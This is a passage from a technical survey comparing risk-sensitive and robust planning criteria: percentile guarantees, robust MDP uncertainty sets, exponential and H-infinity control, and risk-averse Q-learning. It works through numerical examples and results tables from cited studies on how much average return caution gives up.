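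The complaint about outcomes below the percentile is harder to answer, since plan A's bad return could get far worse without changing its guaranteed level at δ = 0.2. Gaussian distributions avoid this problem because their mean and standard deviation determine the whole tail, but a real distribution may include a rare disaster. Replacing the percentile with a worst case over a 95 per cent region does not solve the problem, since models outside the region do not affect the choice.

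*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) makes the cut-off less abrupt by using nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level. For example, a small set might contain the true model with probability at least 0.9 and a large one with certainty. For a fixed policy, the lowest expected value consistent with this information is 0.9 times the worst value in the small set plus 0.1 times the worst value in the large set. A model outside the small set in which the policy does disastrously therefore lowers this expected value, but doesn't determine it alone.

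Non-convexity is mainly a problem for computation. Suppose there are ten equally likely models and δ = 0.15. One plan earns −40 in the first model and 10 in the other nine, while another earns −40 in the second model and 10 in the other nine. Both have a guaranteed level of 10, because the one bad model has a probability of 0.1, which is less than δ. If a coin toss decides between the plans, the expected return is −15 in each of the first two models. Their combined probability is 0.2, which exceeds δ, so the guaranteed level falls to −15. Because a mixture of two good plans can be bad, a search that moves in small steps may never get from one to the other.

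The tail average at q = 0.15, by contrast, rises from about −23 for either plan to −15 for the coin toss. Adding the mean to the percentile would not help, since all three plans have a mean of 5. Non-convexity is therefore an argument for replacing the percentile with a tail average, but not for giving the mean any particular weight. Other criteria can also be hard to optimise exactly. According to Steimle et al., maximising even a weighted average of a policy's values across several models is NP-hard.

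### From a percentile to a worst case

Exact percentile optimisation is difficult, so the usual approach is to build a robust MDP from a Bayesian credible region, a set that contains the true model with a stated probability given the data. Behzadian and colleagues explain the construction in enough detail to show where the extra caution comes from.

The planner samples many models from the posterior, the distribution over models given the data and prior assumptions. For each state and action, the planner averages the sampled transition probabilities and finds the smallest ball around this average that contains the required share of samples. The uncertainty set U contains every model whose transition probabilities for each state and action lie in the corresponding ball.

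A set of this type is rectangular: it has a separate part for each state and action, and the adversary's choice in one part does not restrict the choice in any other. This makes it possible to work backwards, one state at a time:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here v(s) is the value of starting from state s, and s′ is the next state. Solving robust MDPs with arbitrary uncertainty sets is NP-hard, so the approximation needs rectangularity to be practical.

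If the true model is in U, the policy earns at least the value computed for the worst model in U. The true model is in U with probability at least 1 − δ, so the policy is guaranteed to reach that value with at least the same probability. The true probability of success may be far above 1 − δ, because the policy can also reach the value under many models outside U.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a single decision that has three possible outcomes. Two have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1. Their probabilities are uncertain, roughly as they would be after seeing the outcomes 10, 10 and 1 times, and δ is 0.2. The expected return under the average model is 0.19. The worst model in the credible region gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, which lowers the expected return to 0.025.

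Under the stated distribution, the probability that the bad outcome is that likely is 0.82²⁰, or about 2 per cent, whereas the user had accepted a 20 per cent risk of missing the guarantee. Lobo, Zick and colleagues put the correct percentile at 0.17, while calculating it directly from the distribution gives 0.153. With either figure, the approximation accounts for most of the fall from 0.19 to 0.025.

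The region is too large because it is a ball. It has to cover errors in every direction, including errors that merely shift probability between the two outcomes that pay 0.25, which make no difference to the return. This waste grows with the number of states. For large samples, Lobo, Zick and colleagues prove that any credible region extends further in some direction than the percentile requires, by a factor of at least

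√(χ² quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom) / z

where S is the number of states and both quantiles are at the chosen confidence level. At 95 per cent, the factor is about 1.5 for three states, 2.5 for ten and 5 for fifty.

The method is also more conservative than necessary because it requires all the balls to contain the true transition probabilities simultaneously, when the user only wanted a guarantee for the total return of one policy. To meet this requirement, Behzadian and colleagues divide δ by the number of states times the number of actions. In a machine problem with ten states and two actions, each of the 20 balls must then have a coverage of 99.75 per cent to give an overall coverage of 95 per cent. This division, known as the union bound, adds little conservatism itself, because each ball would still need a coverage of 99.74 per cent if the errors were independent.

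The three-outcome example has only one action, so excessive caution lowers the guarantee without changing the policy. The example therefore cannot show a loss in average return, which occurs only when caution changes the choice of policy.

### Smaller uncertainty sets

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) was an early attempt to reduce the waste. Its method alternates between solving the robust MDP and resizing the uncertainty sets so that they reflect the values that matter for the decision.

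Behzadian and colleagues also changed the shape of the sets. They prove that the shortfall from the best percentile is at most the largest span of the sets divided by 1 − γ, where a set's span is the largest difference in expected value between any two models in it. A set with a large volume can therefore still lead to a small shortfall, as long as it is narrow in the direction that affects the return.

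Their method first solves the ordinary MDP for the average model to estimate the value of each next state. It then penalises errors more heavily for next states whose values are far from typical, which makes the set narrow in that direction, and finally recalculates how large the set must be to keep its coverage. In the three-outcome example, this halves the span while leaving the volume about the same. The guarantee rises from −0.06 for their standard set to 0.16. (The exact percentile of 0.153 is slightly lower than this supposed lower bound, presumably because of sampling error.)

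On five test problems at δ = 0.05, the reshaped sets reduced the guaranteed loss by an average factor of 2.8. The loss is the gap between the guarantee and the best return under the average model, divided by the size of that return. It fell from 1.56 to 0.41 for machine replacement and from 0.77 to 0.12 for balancing a pole on a moving cart, but only from 0.97 to 0.90 for inventory management. When Behzadian and colleagues used guarantees that do not rely on a prior distribution, the average reduction was only a factor of 1.6.

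These improvements are in the guarantees, and a better guarantee can come from a better policy, a more accurate calculation for the same policy, or both. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because even the best percentile will usually be lower than the best return under the average model.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues went further and dispensed with explicit uncertainty sets. A Bellman operator is the calculation that updates the value of each state from the values of possible next states. Their VaR Bellman operator takes a percentile at this point:

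v(s) = max over a of VaR(α) of Σ p̃(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

For each sampled model p̃, the method calculates the expected value of taking action a and then continuing. It takes the α percentile of these values and repeats the calculation for every state and action until the values converge. Setting α = δ/S makes the result a valid lower bound on the percentile criterion. The method is equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty sets have a single flat boundary, placed according to the current estimates of future value. A credible region cannot use these estimates because it has to be valid for all policies at once.

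Lobo, Zick and colleagues compare the 5th percentile of each policy's expected return across models they had set aside for testing. Higher values are better, and the pest-control returns are negative because they are costs.

| Problem | Standard credible region | Reshaped credible region | VaR operator | Mean across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Inventory | 369.7 | 454.1 | 458.0 | 460.6 |
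| Pest control, small version | −5,615 | −5,290 | −3,102 | −3,647 |
| Pest control | −6,013 | −5,408 | −4,577 | −6,933 |

The VaR operator improved the 5th percentile on inventory by 24 per cent compared with the standard region, but by less than 1 per cent compared with the reshaped region. It reduced the two pest-control costs by 45 and 24 per cent compared with the standard region, and by 41 and 15 per cent compared with the reshaped region. The differences in river swimming are well within the margin of error. The method in the last column, which maximises the mean across models, beat the VaR operator in river swimming and on the full pest-control problem when the comparison used the 30th percentile instead of the 5th.

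These figures measure what the policies achieve, unlike the guarantees in the earlier paper. Two other methods build their sets from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose because it holds for a wide range of distributions. On the inventory problem, both scored 0.0 with no variation, which is what a shop earns if it never orders anything. The VaR operator's policy earned at least 458 in 95 per cent of models, so its average return is positive unless it loses more than about 8,700 on average in the other 5 per cent. If the zero scores do come from never ordering, using the looser approximation lost almost all of the available profit at the same value of δ.

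### How caution compounds

The VaR operator still takes a low percentile separately in every state, and the caution at each step can add up to far more caution about the whole plan than intended.

Suppose a plan has three steps, each of which independently earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, so the mean total is 24. A planner who takes the tail average at q = 0.1 at every step assumes a loss at every step and scores the plan at −30, although the probability of three losses is only 0.001. If the planner instead takes the tail average of the total, the score is 4.2, because most of the worst tenth of runs have only one loss. Doing nothing earns 0, so the planner would accept the plan using the tail average of the total but reject it using the stepwise version, giving up an average gain of 24 to guard against three losses. Trained agents that apply a tail measure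 at every step have the same problem.

Someone may want caution at every step, for example because they will have to defend each decision when they make it. The stepwise score is then the intended criterion, and any average return lost by using it is a drawback of that criterion. But if the goal was to protect against the worst tenth of complete runs, the stepwise score is a poor approximation.

Model uncertainty compounds in a similar way when the uncertainty set is rectangular. A project might pass once through ten stages, each with an uncertain expected profit. These uncertainties are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the only choice is whether to do the whole project. Errors in different stages partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √10, or about 3.2, and its true 5th percentile is 5.2 below its mean. An adversary who can push every stage to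 its own 5th percentile lowers the total by 16.4. Dividing δ by the ten stages, as a formal guarantee requires, increases the reduction to 25.8.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed a remedy in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They let the parameters deviate from their estimated values only a limited number of times, so an adversary who uses a deviation in one state has fewer left for the others. This applies the idea of Bertsimas and Sim's budget to sequential decisions. If each of ten states independently has a 5 per cent chance of a serious deviation, the probability that no more than two deviate is almost 99 per cent. A plan that can survive any two deviations is therefore safe enough for most purposes. If each deviation causes the same loss, the plan allows for a fifth of what a rectangular adversary could inflict by causing deviations in all ten states.

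The remedy makes the computation harder, because what the adversary may do in one state now depends on what has happened in others. When only the rewards are uncertain, Mannor, Mebel and Xu showed how to compute the best randomised policy efficiently. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two time periods and a single uncertain reward at the end.

A limit on deviations also makes sense only if they have separate causes. One batch of faulty parts can damage every machine in a factory, causing many deviations at once. Goyal and Grand-Clément's approach fits such cases better. They describe the transitions in different states through a smaller number of shared factors, and the adversary changes the factors. Several states can then deteriorate together, but only in ways that the factors allow.

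### What the criterion costs and what the approximation costs

In the ten-stage project, the lost average return can be attributed exactly to either the percentile criterion or its rectangular approximation. A manager using the exact criterion at δ = 0.05 rejects the project if its mean profit is below 5.2, while one using the approximation with the divided δ rejects it if the mean is below 25.8. Rejecting a project with a mean of 4 therefore loses average return because of the criterion itself, but the loss from rejecting one with a mean of 20 is due to the approximation, since that project would be profitable in more than 95 per cent of the plausible models.

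The results on real test problems are less tidy. On inventory and the small pest-control problem in the table above, the method that maximises the mean had a better 5th percentile than both credible-region methods, even though they gave up average return to protect a low percentile. With the same δ, the VaR operator overtook the mean method on the small pest-control problem. On inventory it still trailed the mean method, but it closed about 97 per cent of the standard region's gap and about 60 per cent of the reshaped region's much smaller gap. Because the VaR operator and the credible-region methods shared the same criterion, the criterion cannot explain why the credible-region methods did worse.

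The ranking is different on the full pest-control problem, where the VaR operator beat the mean method by a wide margin at the 5th percentile and the credible regions also beat the mean method. Even a crude approximation to the percentile can therefore provide protection that maximising the mean does not.

The percentile criterion itself, rather than its approximation, most clearly lowers average return when probability is concentrated on a few outcomes. At δ = 0.05, an exact calculation still chooses plan C over plan B, even though C has a much lower mean. Giving the mean a modest weight changes that choice, which reshaping the uncertainty sets cannot do. When uncertainty is closer to Gaussian, the percentile already gives the mean substantial weight, so a planner who finds the policy too cautious has more to gain from a better approximation than from a new criterion.

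## Risk-sensitive control

For Gaussian returns, the percentile criterion amounted to the mean minus a charge for spread. Control engineers, who design automatic regulators for systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors, have worked since the 1970s with a criterion that makes a similar trade for other distributions too. The exponential criterion scores a return R as

J(θ) = −(1/θ) · log E[exp(−θR)]

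The risk parameter θ is positive, and a higher value means more caution. Because exp(−θR) grows rapidly as R falls, low returns dominate the expectation. The logarithm and the division by −θ convert the result back into units of return, so a plan that always returns 5 scores 5 at every θ.

### Between the mean and the worst case

When θ is small, exp(−θR) is close to 1 − θR + ½θ²R². Taking the expectation, and using log(1 + u) ≈ u − ½u², gives

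log E[exp(−θR)] ≈ −θE[R] + ½θ²(E[R²] − E[R]²)

The bracket on the right is the variance, so dividing by −θ leaves

J(θ) ≈ E[R] − (θ/2) · Var(R)

As θ goes to 0, the charge for variance disappears and only the mean remains.

For large θ, suppose that the lowest possible return is m and that it occurs with probability p. Then E[exp(−θR)] lies between p·exp(−θm) and exp(−θm), and therefore

m ≤ J(θ) ≤ m + (1/θ) · log(1/p)

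The gap between the two limits shrinks to zero as θ grows, so the exponential criterion approaches the worst case. It depends on the downside alone only as θ goes to infinity. At any finite θ, improving any outcome raises the score, so plan D, which tied with plan C under the worst-case criterion, beats it.

The exponential criterion selects plan A when θ is below about 0.0018, plan B from there up to about 0.23, and plan C above that. It therefore selects B, the compromise plan, over a more than hundredfold range of θ, without any explicit weight on the mean.

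The upper bound in the inequality shows that the weight on good outcomes can become negligible. Plan B has a one-in-ten chance of −10, so at θ = 0.1 its score cannot exceed −10 + 10 · log 10, or 13.03, however good its other outcome is. It already scores 13.00. If its good return rose from 70 to 1,000, its mean would rise by 837 but its score by only 0.03. Under the mixed criterion with q = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the same improvement would raise the score by about 418. Choosing plans with a cautious θ can therefore sacrifice almost any amount of average return, well before θ reaches the limit.

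### Why an exponential

The survey *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) traces the field to Howard and Matheson (1972), who studied the risk-sensitive criterion for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The motive was to find a criterion that accounts for fluctuations around the mean. The obvious candidate, a weighted sum of mean and variance, is not time-consistent, meaning that the plan that looks best today may include a later action that is no longer best under the same criterion when the time comes.

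The exponential avoids this problem because the exponential of a sum is a product. A planner can work backwards from the end, multiplying where ordinary planning adds:

W(s) = min over a of Σ p(s′) · exp(−θ · r(s, a, s′)) · W(s′)

Here W(s) is the lowest achievable expectation of exp(−θ × remaining reward) from state s.

The exponential criterion also doesn't compound caution across steps, unlike the stepwise tail average. In the earlier example of three independent steps, each step scores 5.06 at θ = 0.1, and the whole plan scores exactly three times that, 15.2. A planner can calculate step by step and still get the score for the complete run.

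Discounting complicates this arrangement because it makes the risk parameter change over time. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so the planner has to apply a risk parameter of θγᵗ to it. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the parameter ten steps ahead is about a tenth of its starting value. Biswas and Borkar note that the usual backward calculation does not apply to discounted problems unless the planner treats the risk parameter as an extra variable.

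Jacobson (1973) applied the criterion to linear systems with normal disturbances and quadratic costs, the standard setting in control engineering, and found that the resulting controller also solves a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Whittle (1981) generalised this work in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*. He showed that the best control remains a linear function of the state, and that a version of the Kalman filter, the usual estimation tool, still works when the state has to be estimated. (Whittle's θ has the opposite sign, so his cautious controllers have a negative θ.) Hansen and Sargent's (1995) discounted version of the problem is widely used and has an exact solution, which *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) uses to check the accuracy of a new learning method.

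### A bold plan and a safe plan

For normally distributed returns, the small-θ formula is exact at every θ. Suppose a bold plan has a mean of 10 and a variance of 36, while a safe plan has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. Their scores are

J(bold) = 10 − 18θ

J(safe) = 3 − 0.5θ

Both plans score 2.8 at θ = 0.4. Above that value, the criterion selects the safe plan, whose average return is 7 lower.

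Whether this is excessive depends on which outcomes the decision-maker fears. The bold plan loses money about 5 per cent of the time and returns less than the safe plan's mean about 12 per cent of the time. At q = 0.05, the bold plan's tail average is −2.4 and the safe plan's is 0.9, so a pure tail-average criterion also selects the safe plan. The mixed criterion with the same q selects the bold plan when w exceeds about 0.32.

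As with the Gaussian percentile, there is a limit on how much average return the criterion can waste. If the plan with the best mean has mean m and variance σ², and the plan with the best score has mean m* and variance σ*², then

m − m* ≤ (θ/2) · (σ² − σ*²)

Giving up one unit of average return must reduce the variance by at least 2/θ to be worthwhile. At θ = 0.4 that is 5 units of variance, the rate in the example. At θ = 10 it is 0.2, a trade few people would accept. Normal returns have no lowest value, so as θ grows both scores fall without limit and the ranking comes to depend on variance alone.

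The right θ also depends on the size of the stakes. If every return in the example doubles, the means become 20 and 6, the variances become 144 and 4, and the θ at which the preferred plan changes falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A manager who uses θ = 0.3 would choose the bold plan for the small project and the safe plan for an otherwise identical project twice the size. Some people become more cautious as the stakes rise, but a manager who reuses the same θ across projects may lose average return without meaning to. With tail averages and mixed criteria, doubling all returns doubles every score, so the ranking stays the same.

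### Breakdown

Control engineers usually work with costs. For a cost C, the criterion becomes (1/θ) · log E[exp(θC)], and lower is better. Let x be a normal disturbance with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the cost be x²/2. The density of x falls off like exp(−x²/2σ²), while the exponential of the cost grows like exp(θx²/2). Multiplying the two and integrating gives

E[exp(θx²/2)] = 1/√(1 − θσ²) if θσ² < 1

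If θσ² is 1 or more, the exponential grows at least as fast as the density falls, and the expectation is infinite.

With σ² = 1, the mean cost is 0.5. The score is 0.69 at θ = 0.5, 1.28 at θ = 0.9 and 2.33 at θ = 0.99. At θ = 1 it is infinite, even though the system and its mean cost are unchanged. If every available controller has an infinite score, the criterion cannot rank them. Whittle called this condition neurotic breakdown. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes it as a form of infeasibility caused by too large a risk parameter, and uses "euphoric breakdown" for its counterpart, in which the score has no lower limit.

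The criterion can select a controller with a much higher mean cost before it breaks down completely. For example, one controller might hold the variance at 1 but use fuel that adds 10 to the cost, while another uses no fuel and lets the variance rise to 2. Their mean costs are 10.5 and 1. At θ = 0.4 they score 10.6 and 2.0, so the criterion selects the second. At θ = 0.5 the second controller's score is infinite, so the criterion selects the first, even though its mean cost is about ten times as high. The switch happens within about 0.00001 of θ = 0.5.

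Breakdown can occur only when the cost has no upper limit, so it cannot occur with plans like A, B and C. Deviations and costs in a real machine are limited, so an infinite score comes from modelling the machine with a quadratic cost and a normal disturbance. The resulting loss in average performance is partly due to the model.

The problem persists in recent control papers. *Coordinated Mean-Field Control for Systemic Risk* (2025) models a central bank that monitors a banking system while an adversary disturbs the mean and variance of the system's condition. A solution exists only while the bank's control power exceeds the adversary's strength over both the mean and the variance, and the smaller margin sets the limit. In simulations inside the stable region, the total cost depended heavily on the adversary's strength over the variance and very little on its strength over the mean.

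Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, study how to bring a system from one normal distribution of states to another by a deadline. The ordinary problem has a closed-form solution, but the exponential version does not. When noise and control enter the system through the same channels, they prove that a unique solution exists near the ordinary one, which corresponds to θ = 0. How far θ can rise before the solution disappears remains open. They also note that when costs vary widely, a designer may prefer a conservative controller that "might be worse on average" but does better in the worst case.

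### A worst case with a penalty

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, connects the exponential criterion to planning against an adversary. Write P for the trusted distribution over outcomes and Q for the adversary's. Then

−(1/θ) · log E_P[exp(−θR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/θ) · KL(Q‖P) }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much Q differs from P. It equals the sum of q · log(q/p) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

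Unlike the adversary behind the tail average, this one may multiply a probability by any factor. It tries to minimise the score, but every departure from P adds a penalty to that score. It does best by making each q proportional to p · exp(−θR). For plan A at θ = 0.01, this raises the probability of losing 200 from 0.1 to 0.69. The expected return under Q is −107.2 and the penalty is 100.4, so the total is −6.8, which equals plan A's exponential score. A small θ increases the penalty for a given departure and keeps Q near P, which is another way to see why the criterion approaches the mean.

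Osogami proves the equivalence for whole Markov decision processes, where the adversary changes the transition probabilities and is penalized for the expected divergence at each step. A designer who chooses the criterion to protect against bad luck in a known model therefore also gets some protection against errors in the model. Osogami notes that efficient methods exist for these risk-sensitive problems, so solving them is a practical way to find a robust policy.

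Osogami also shows that taking a tail average at every step is equivalent to a robust MDP in which the adversary can multiply transition probabilities by a fixed factor. He objects that a single factor is too inflexible, because a large one gives favourable outcomes no weight and a small one may give too little protection. He proposes averaging several tail averages with different tail fractions. The mixed criterion, which adds the mean to a tail average, is the simplest case of this, since the mean is the tail average at q = 1.

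### H-infinity control

In H-infinity control, the designer explicitly assumes an opponent like Jacobson's, who picks the disturbance subject to a limit on its energy, the sum of its squares over time. The system's output combines deviations from the target with control effort. The H-infinity norm of the controlled system is the largest factor by which any disturbance is amplified in that output. If the norm is below β, the output energy never exceeds β² times the disturbance energy.

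H2 control, by contrast, minimises the average cost when the disturbance is white noise, which is random and equally strong at all frequencies. On a plot of the system's cost against the frequency of the disturbance, H2 control minimises the area under the curve, and H-infinity control lowers the peak. Mixed H2/H-infinity control minimises the average cost among controllers that keep the peak below a chosen bound.

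*Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact mixed controller and compares it with the pure H2 and pure H∞ designs on standard models of a chemical reactor and an aircraft. The tables label the values as norms, but the plots treat the same values as squared norms, which are costs.

| System | Controller | Average cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
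| Reactor | H-infinity | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Reactor | Mixed, bound 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Reactor | Mixed, bound 12 | 6.17 | 12 |
| Reactor | H2 | 6.06 | 14.01 |
| Aircraft | H-infinity | 58.94 | 58.94 |
| Aircraft | Mixed, bound 60 | 57.92 | 60 |
| Aircraft | Mixed, bound 68 | 54.94 | 68 |
| Aircraft | H2 | 54.28 | 81.31 |

On the reactor, the average cost of the pure worst-case design is 64 per cent higher than that of the H2 design. The mixed controller with a bound of 12 raises the average cost by only 2 per cent and still achieves about half of the possible reduction in the worst case. On the aircraft, the average cost of the pure worst-case design is only 9 per cent above the best average, and the controller with a bound of 68 reduces that gap to 1 per cent.

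These figures fit the slope argument where it applies. On both systems, as the average first rises from its minimum, the worst case falls by 18 to 20 units for each unit added to the average. The systems differ when the worst case rises from its own minimum. Letting the reactor's worst case rise by 0.06 lowers its average by 0.74, but letting the aircraft's rise by 1.06 lowers its average by only 1.02. The worst case is the highest point over all frequencies, so it tends to have a kink at its minimum, and the slope argument doesn't apply at a kink. Both systems come from one benchmark collection, so the pattern may not be general.

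The mixed design sets a bound instead of a weight, but the two are closely related. Malik and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to ordinary average-cost control with noise that is stronger than white noise at the frequencies where the bound would otherwise fail and equal to it elsewhere. The bound therefore determines how much extra weight each frequency receives. An exact mixed controller needs infinitely many internal variables, but this makes little difference in practice. On the reactor, an approximation of order eight had the same average cost to the precision shown, and its worst case was 10.008, slightly above the bound of 10.

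Older and simpler methods minimise an upper bound on the average cost instead of the cost itself. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such method. In its small example, the controller with the lowest average cost has an H2 norm of 9.92 and an H-infinity norm of 9.26. When the H-infinity norm must stay below β = 14, the method returns a controller with norms of 9.95 and 8.50. The average cost is the square of the H2 norm, so it rises by 0.6 per cent. This increase comes entirely from the approximation, because the first controller already satisfied the bound and an exact method would have kept it.

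With β = 6 the norms are 12.7 and 5.93, and the average cost is 64 per cent above its minimum. Here the bound does rule out the controller with the lowest average cost, so some of the increase is due to the guarantee. It is hard to tell how much, because the upper bound being minimised is 60 per cent above the average cost of the controller the method returns.

In this example, where both norms refer to the same output, the controller equation has the same form as the one for the exponential criterion, with 1/β² in place of θ. Minimising the upper bound therefore minimises the exponential score, apart from a constant factor. The method is exact for a designer who wants that score, but only approximate for one who wants the lowest average cost with the norm held below β. The smallest norm that any controller can achieve in the example is about 5.24, which corresponds to θ = 0.036. Breakdown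 occurs at exactly that value, because a higher θ would require a smaller norm than any controller can achieve. As β grows, θ goes to 0 and the method becomes ordinary average-cost control, as *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) also notes.

Computing such controllers has become easier. Pai and colleagues prove that every point where the gradient of their objective is zero is a global optimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor controller. On their largest single-output example, an iterative method took about half a second, while a general convex solver took more than two minutes.

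A controller designed for the worst disturbance can still perform poorly against a weaker adversary. Kargin, Hajar and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon*, let an adversary choose the distribution of the disturbances within a distance r of the assumed one. They measured regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows all disturbances in advance. In one set of tests on three systems, the H-infinity controller, which is designed for the worst disturbance, had a higher worst-case regret than the H2 controller on all three at r = 0.05 and r = 1. On one system at r = 0.05, its regret was two and a half times as high. At r = 10, which allows the assumed distribution to be badly wrong, its regret was 4 and 22 per cent lower on two systems but 29 per cent higher on the third.

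### Early learning methods

All of these methods need a model of the system. Q-learning, the standard method for learning without one, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each trial it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Heger (1994) adapted it to the worst case, as Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, recounts in a short history of risk-averse learning. For returns, Heger's rule amounts to keeping the lowest target seen so far:

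Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The estimates start high and can only fall. A program that tries plan B will eventually receive −10, and no number of later returns of 70 can raise the estimate. It will then settle on plan C. Since the worst case of a whole run is the same whether computed at once or step by step, this pessimism comes from the criterion rather than the stepwise calculation.

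Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive and saw no obvious way to turn the exponential criterion into a learning method that works without a model. When their method updates its estimates, it multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and values close to 1 approach Heger's worst case. At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size, and the estimates for plans A, B and C settle at 25, 50 and 0. Plan B ranks first for every κ between about 0.17 and 0.97. The method finds this compromise, which Heger's rule misses, because good outcomes still carry weight in each update.

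Gaskett (2003) was concerned with a different source of trouble, namely that a program may not have full control over its own later actions. His β-pessimistic Q-learning replaces the value of the best next action with

(1 − β) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose a robot on a path beside a cliff can walk on, for a return of 10, or step over the edge, for −100. With β = 0.1, the path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot prefers a detour worth 5. With β = 1, the path is worth −100, even if the robot never steps over the edge. Gaskett offered intermediate values of β as a compromise between this extreme pessimism and the optimism of ordinary Q-learning. This β mixes the best and worst actions, so unlike w it puts no weight on an average over chance outcomes.

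These rules change which policy a program ends up with, but the program may still do damage while it is learning. To reduce that danger, García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a safe but mediocre policy and add small random changes to its actions. When the program reaches an unfamiliar state, it returns to the original policy. The size of the changes determines the risk. With no changes, a helicopter that starts with a safe policy will never crash, but its flying won't improve. Its low average return comes from restricted exploration and would remain low under any criterion, including the mean.

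## Planning experiments with fully specified models

Unlike a learning program, a planner that already has a model of the problem, or a list of plausible models, does not explore or train, so if its plan has a low average return, the cause is either the criterion or the method of computing the plan. Four research groups have used such planners to compare plans that consider only the downside with plans that also count the mean. Their results depend partly on whether the uncertainty was in the costs, in the transition probabilities, or only in chance outcomes.

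### Uncertain costs

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, planned the maintenance of a machine that wears out in stages. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps it running. Running costs rise with wear, and the planner knows each one only to within an interval, which also widens with wear. The criterion is a weighted sum of the nominal cost, which assumes every running cost is at the middle of its interval, and the worst-case cost, which assumes every running cost is at the top.

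The plan with the lowest nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, compared with 18.76 and 25.68 for the pure worst-case plan. Ignoring the mean therefore raises the nominal cost by 1.97 and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60, a change of about 12 per cent in each. Given the intervals, the whole 1.97 increase comes from the worst-case criterion, because the algorithm solves the problem exactly and, when plans tie on worst-case cost, starts from the one with the lowest nominal cost.

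The algorithm also finds the rest of the efficient frontier. As w rises from 0, one plan stays optimal over a range of weights, and then a neighbouring plan becomes optimal. The algorithm follows these changes up to w = 1 and so finds an optimal plan for every weight. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

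Here too, mixing amounts to shrinking the uncertainty set. Whatever the policy, the worst case puts every running cost at the top of its interval. If a running cost has midpoint c and the interval extends δ to either side, the mixed criterion charges

w · c + (1 − w) · (c + δ) = c + (1 − w) · δ

The mixed plan at w = 0.5 is therefore the pure worst-case plan for intervals half as wide.

There is some reason to think the intervals were too wide, or at least that the worst case was remote. Xu and Mannor drew the running costs at random 300 times and scored each plan with a series of averages that put more and more emphasis on high costs, the most extreme of which is almost equal to the highest cost among the 300 draws. Plans with w near 1 did best on the ordinary average and worse on the extreme ones. But the plotted values go no higher than 1.4 times the lowest nominal cost, or about 24, while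 the worst-case cost of the mean-only plan is 29.28. The pure worst-case plan's average cost is 12 per cent higher, and the extra cost protects against a combination of costs that the 300 random draws did not come close to producing.

Brown and colleagues used probability distributions instead of intervals for the costs of their four-state factory machine. The cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing has a low mean but a long upper tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 sets of costs and chose q = 0.01, so the tail average covers the 20 worst sets.

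At w = 1 the best policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average in every state. At w = 0 it always replaces them in the fourth state and sometimes in the second and third. Policies for weights in between replace parts less often than the policy at w = 0. Randomising between replacing and not replacing is a form of diversification, because if the two costs are independent, the policy is only partly exposed to an unexpectedly high value of either one. In a factory with many machines, a replacement probability of 0.3 in a given state means replacing parts in three tenths of the machines in that state.

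Brown and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement in robustness for a small sacrifice in expected return. They compare the mixed policies with the mean-only policy, so this is mainly an argument against w = 1. The comparison does not show how much average return a manager who already uses w = 0 would recover by putting a little weight on the mean.

Their method, called BROIL, is fast because uncertain costs leave the problem linear. Let x again stand for the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Under the i-th set of rewards rᵢ, the expected return is rᵢᵀx. With N sets of rewards and average rewards r̄, the planner solves

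max over x and b of w · r̄ᵀx + (1 − w) · [b − Σ max(b − rᵢᵀx, 0) / (qN)]

This is a linear program for every w, including 0 and 1, so the solver finds an exact optimum and none of the differences between the policies come from approximation. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

### What counts as a bad outcome

Brown and colleagues also applied BROIL to a small grid of white and red cells, where a robot has to reach an exit without knowing the penalty for either colour. In the one demonstration it has seen, a person walked to the exit over white cells. This suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much. The demonstration also does not cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way to the exit crosses red cells. The planner drew 2,000 plausible sets of penalties based on the demonstration and used q = 0.05.

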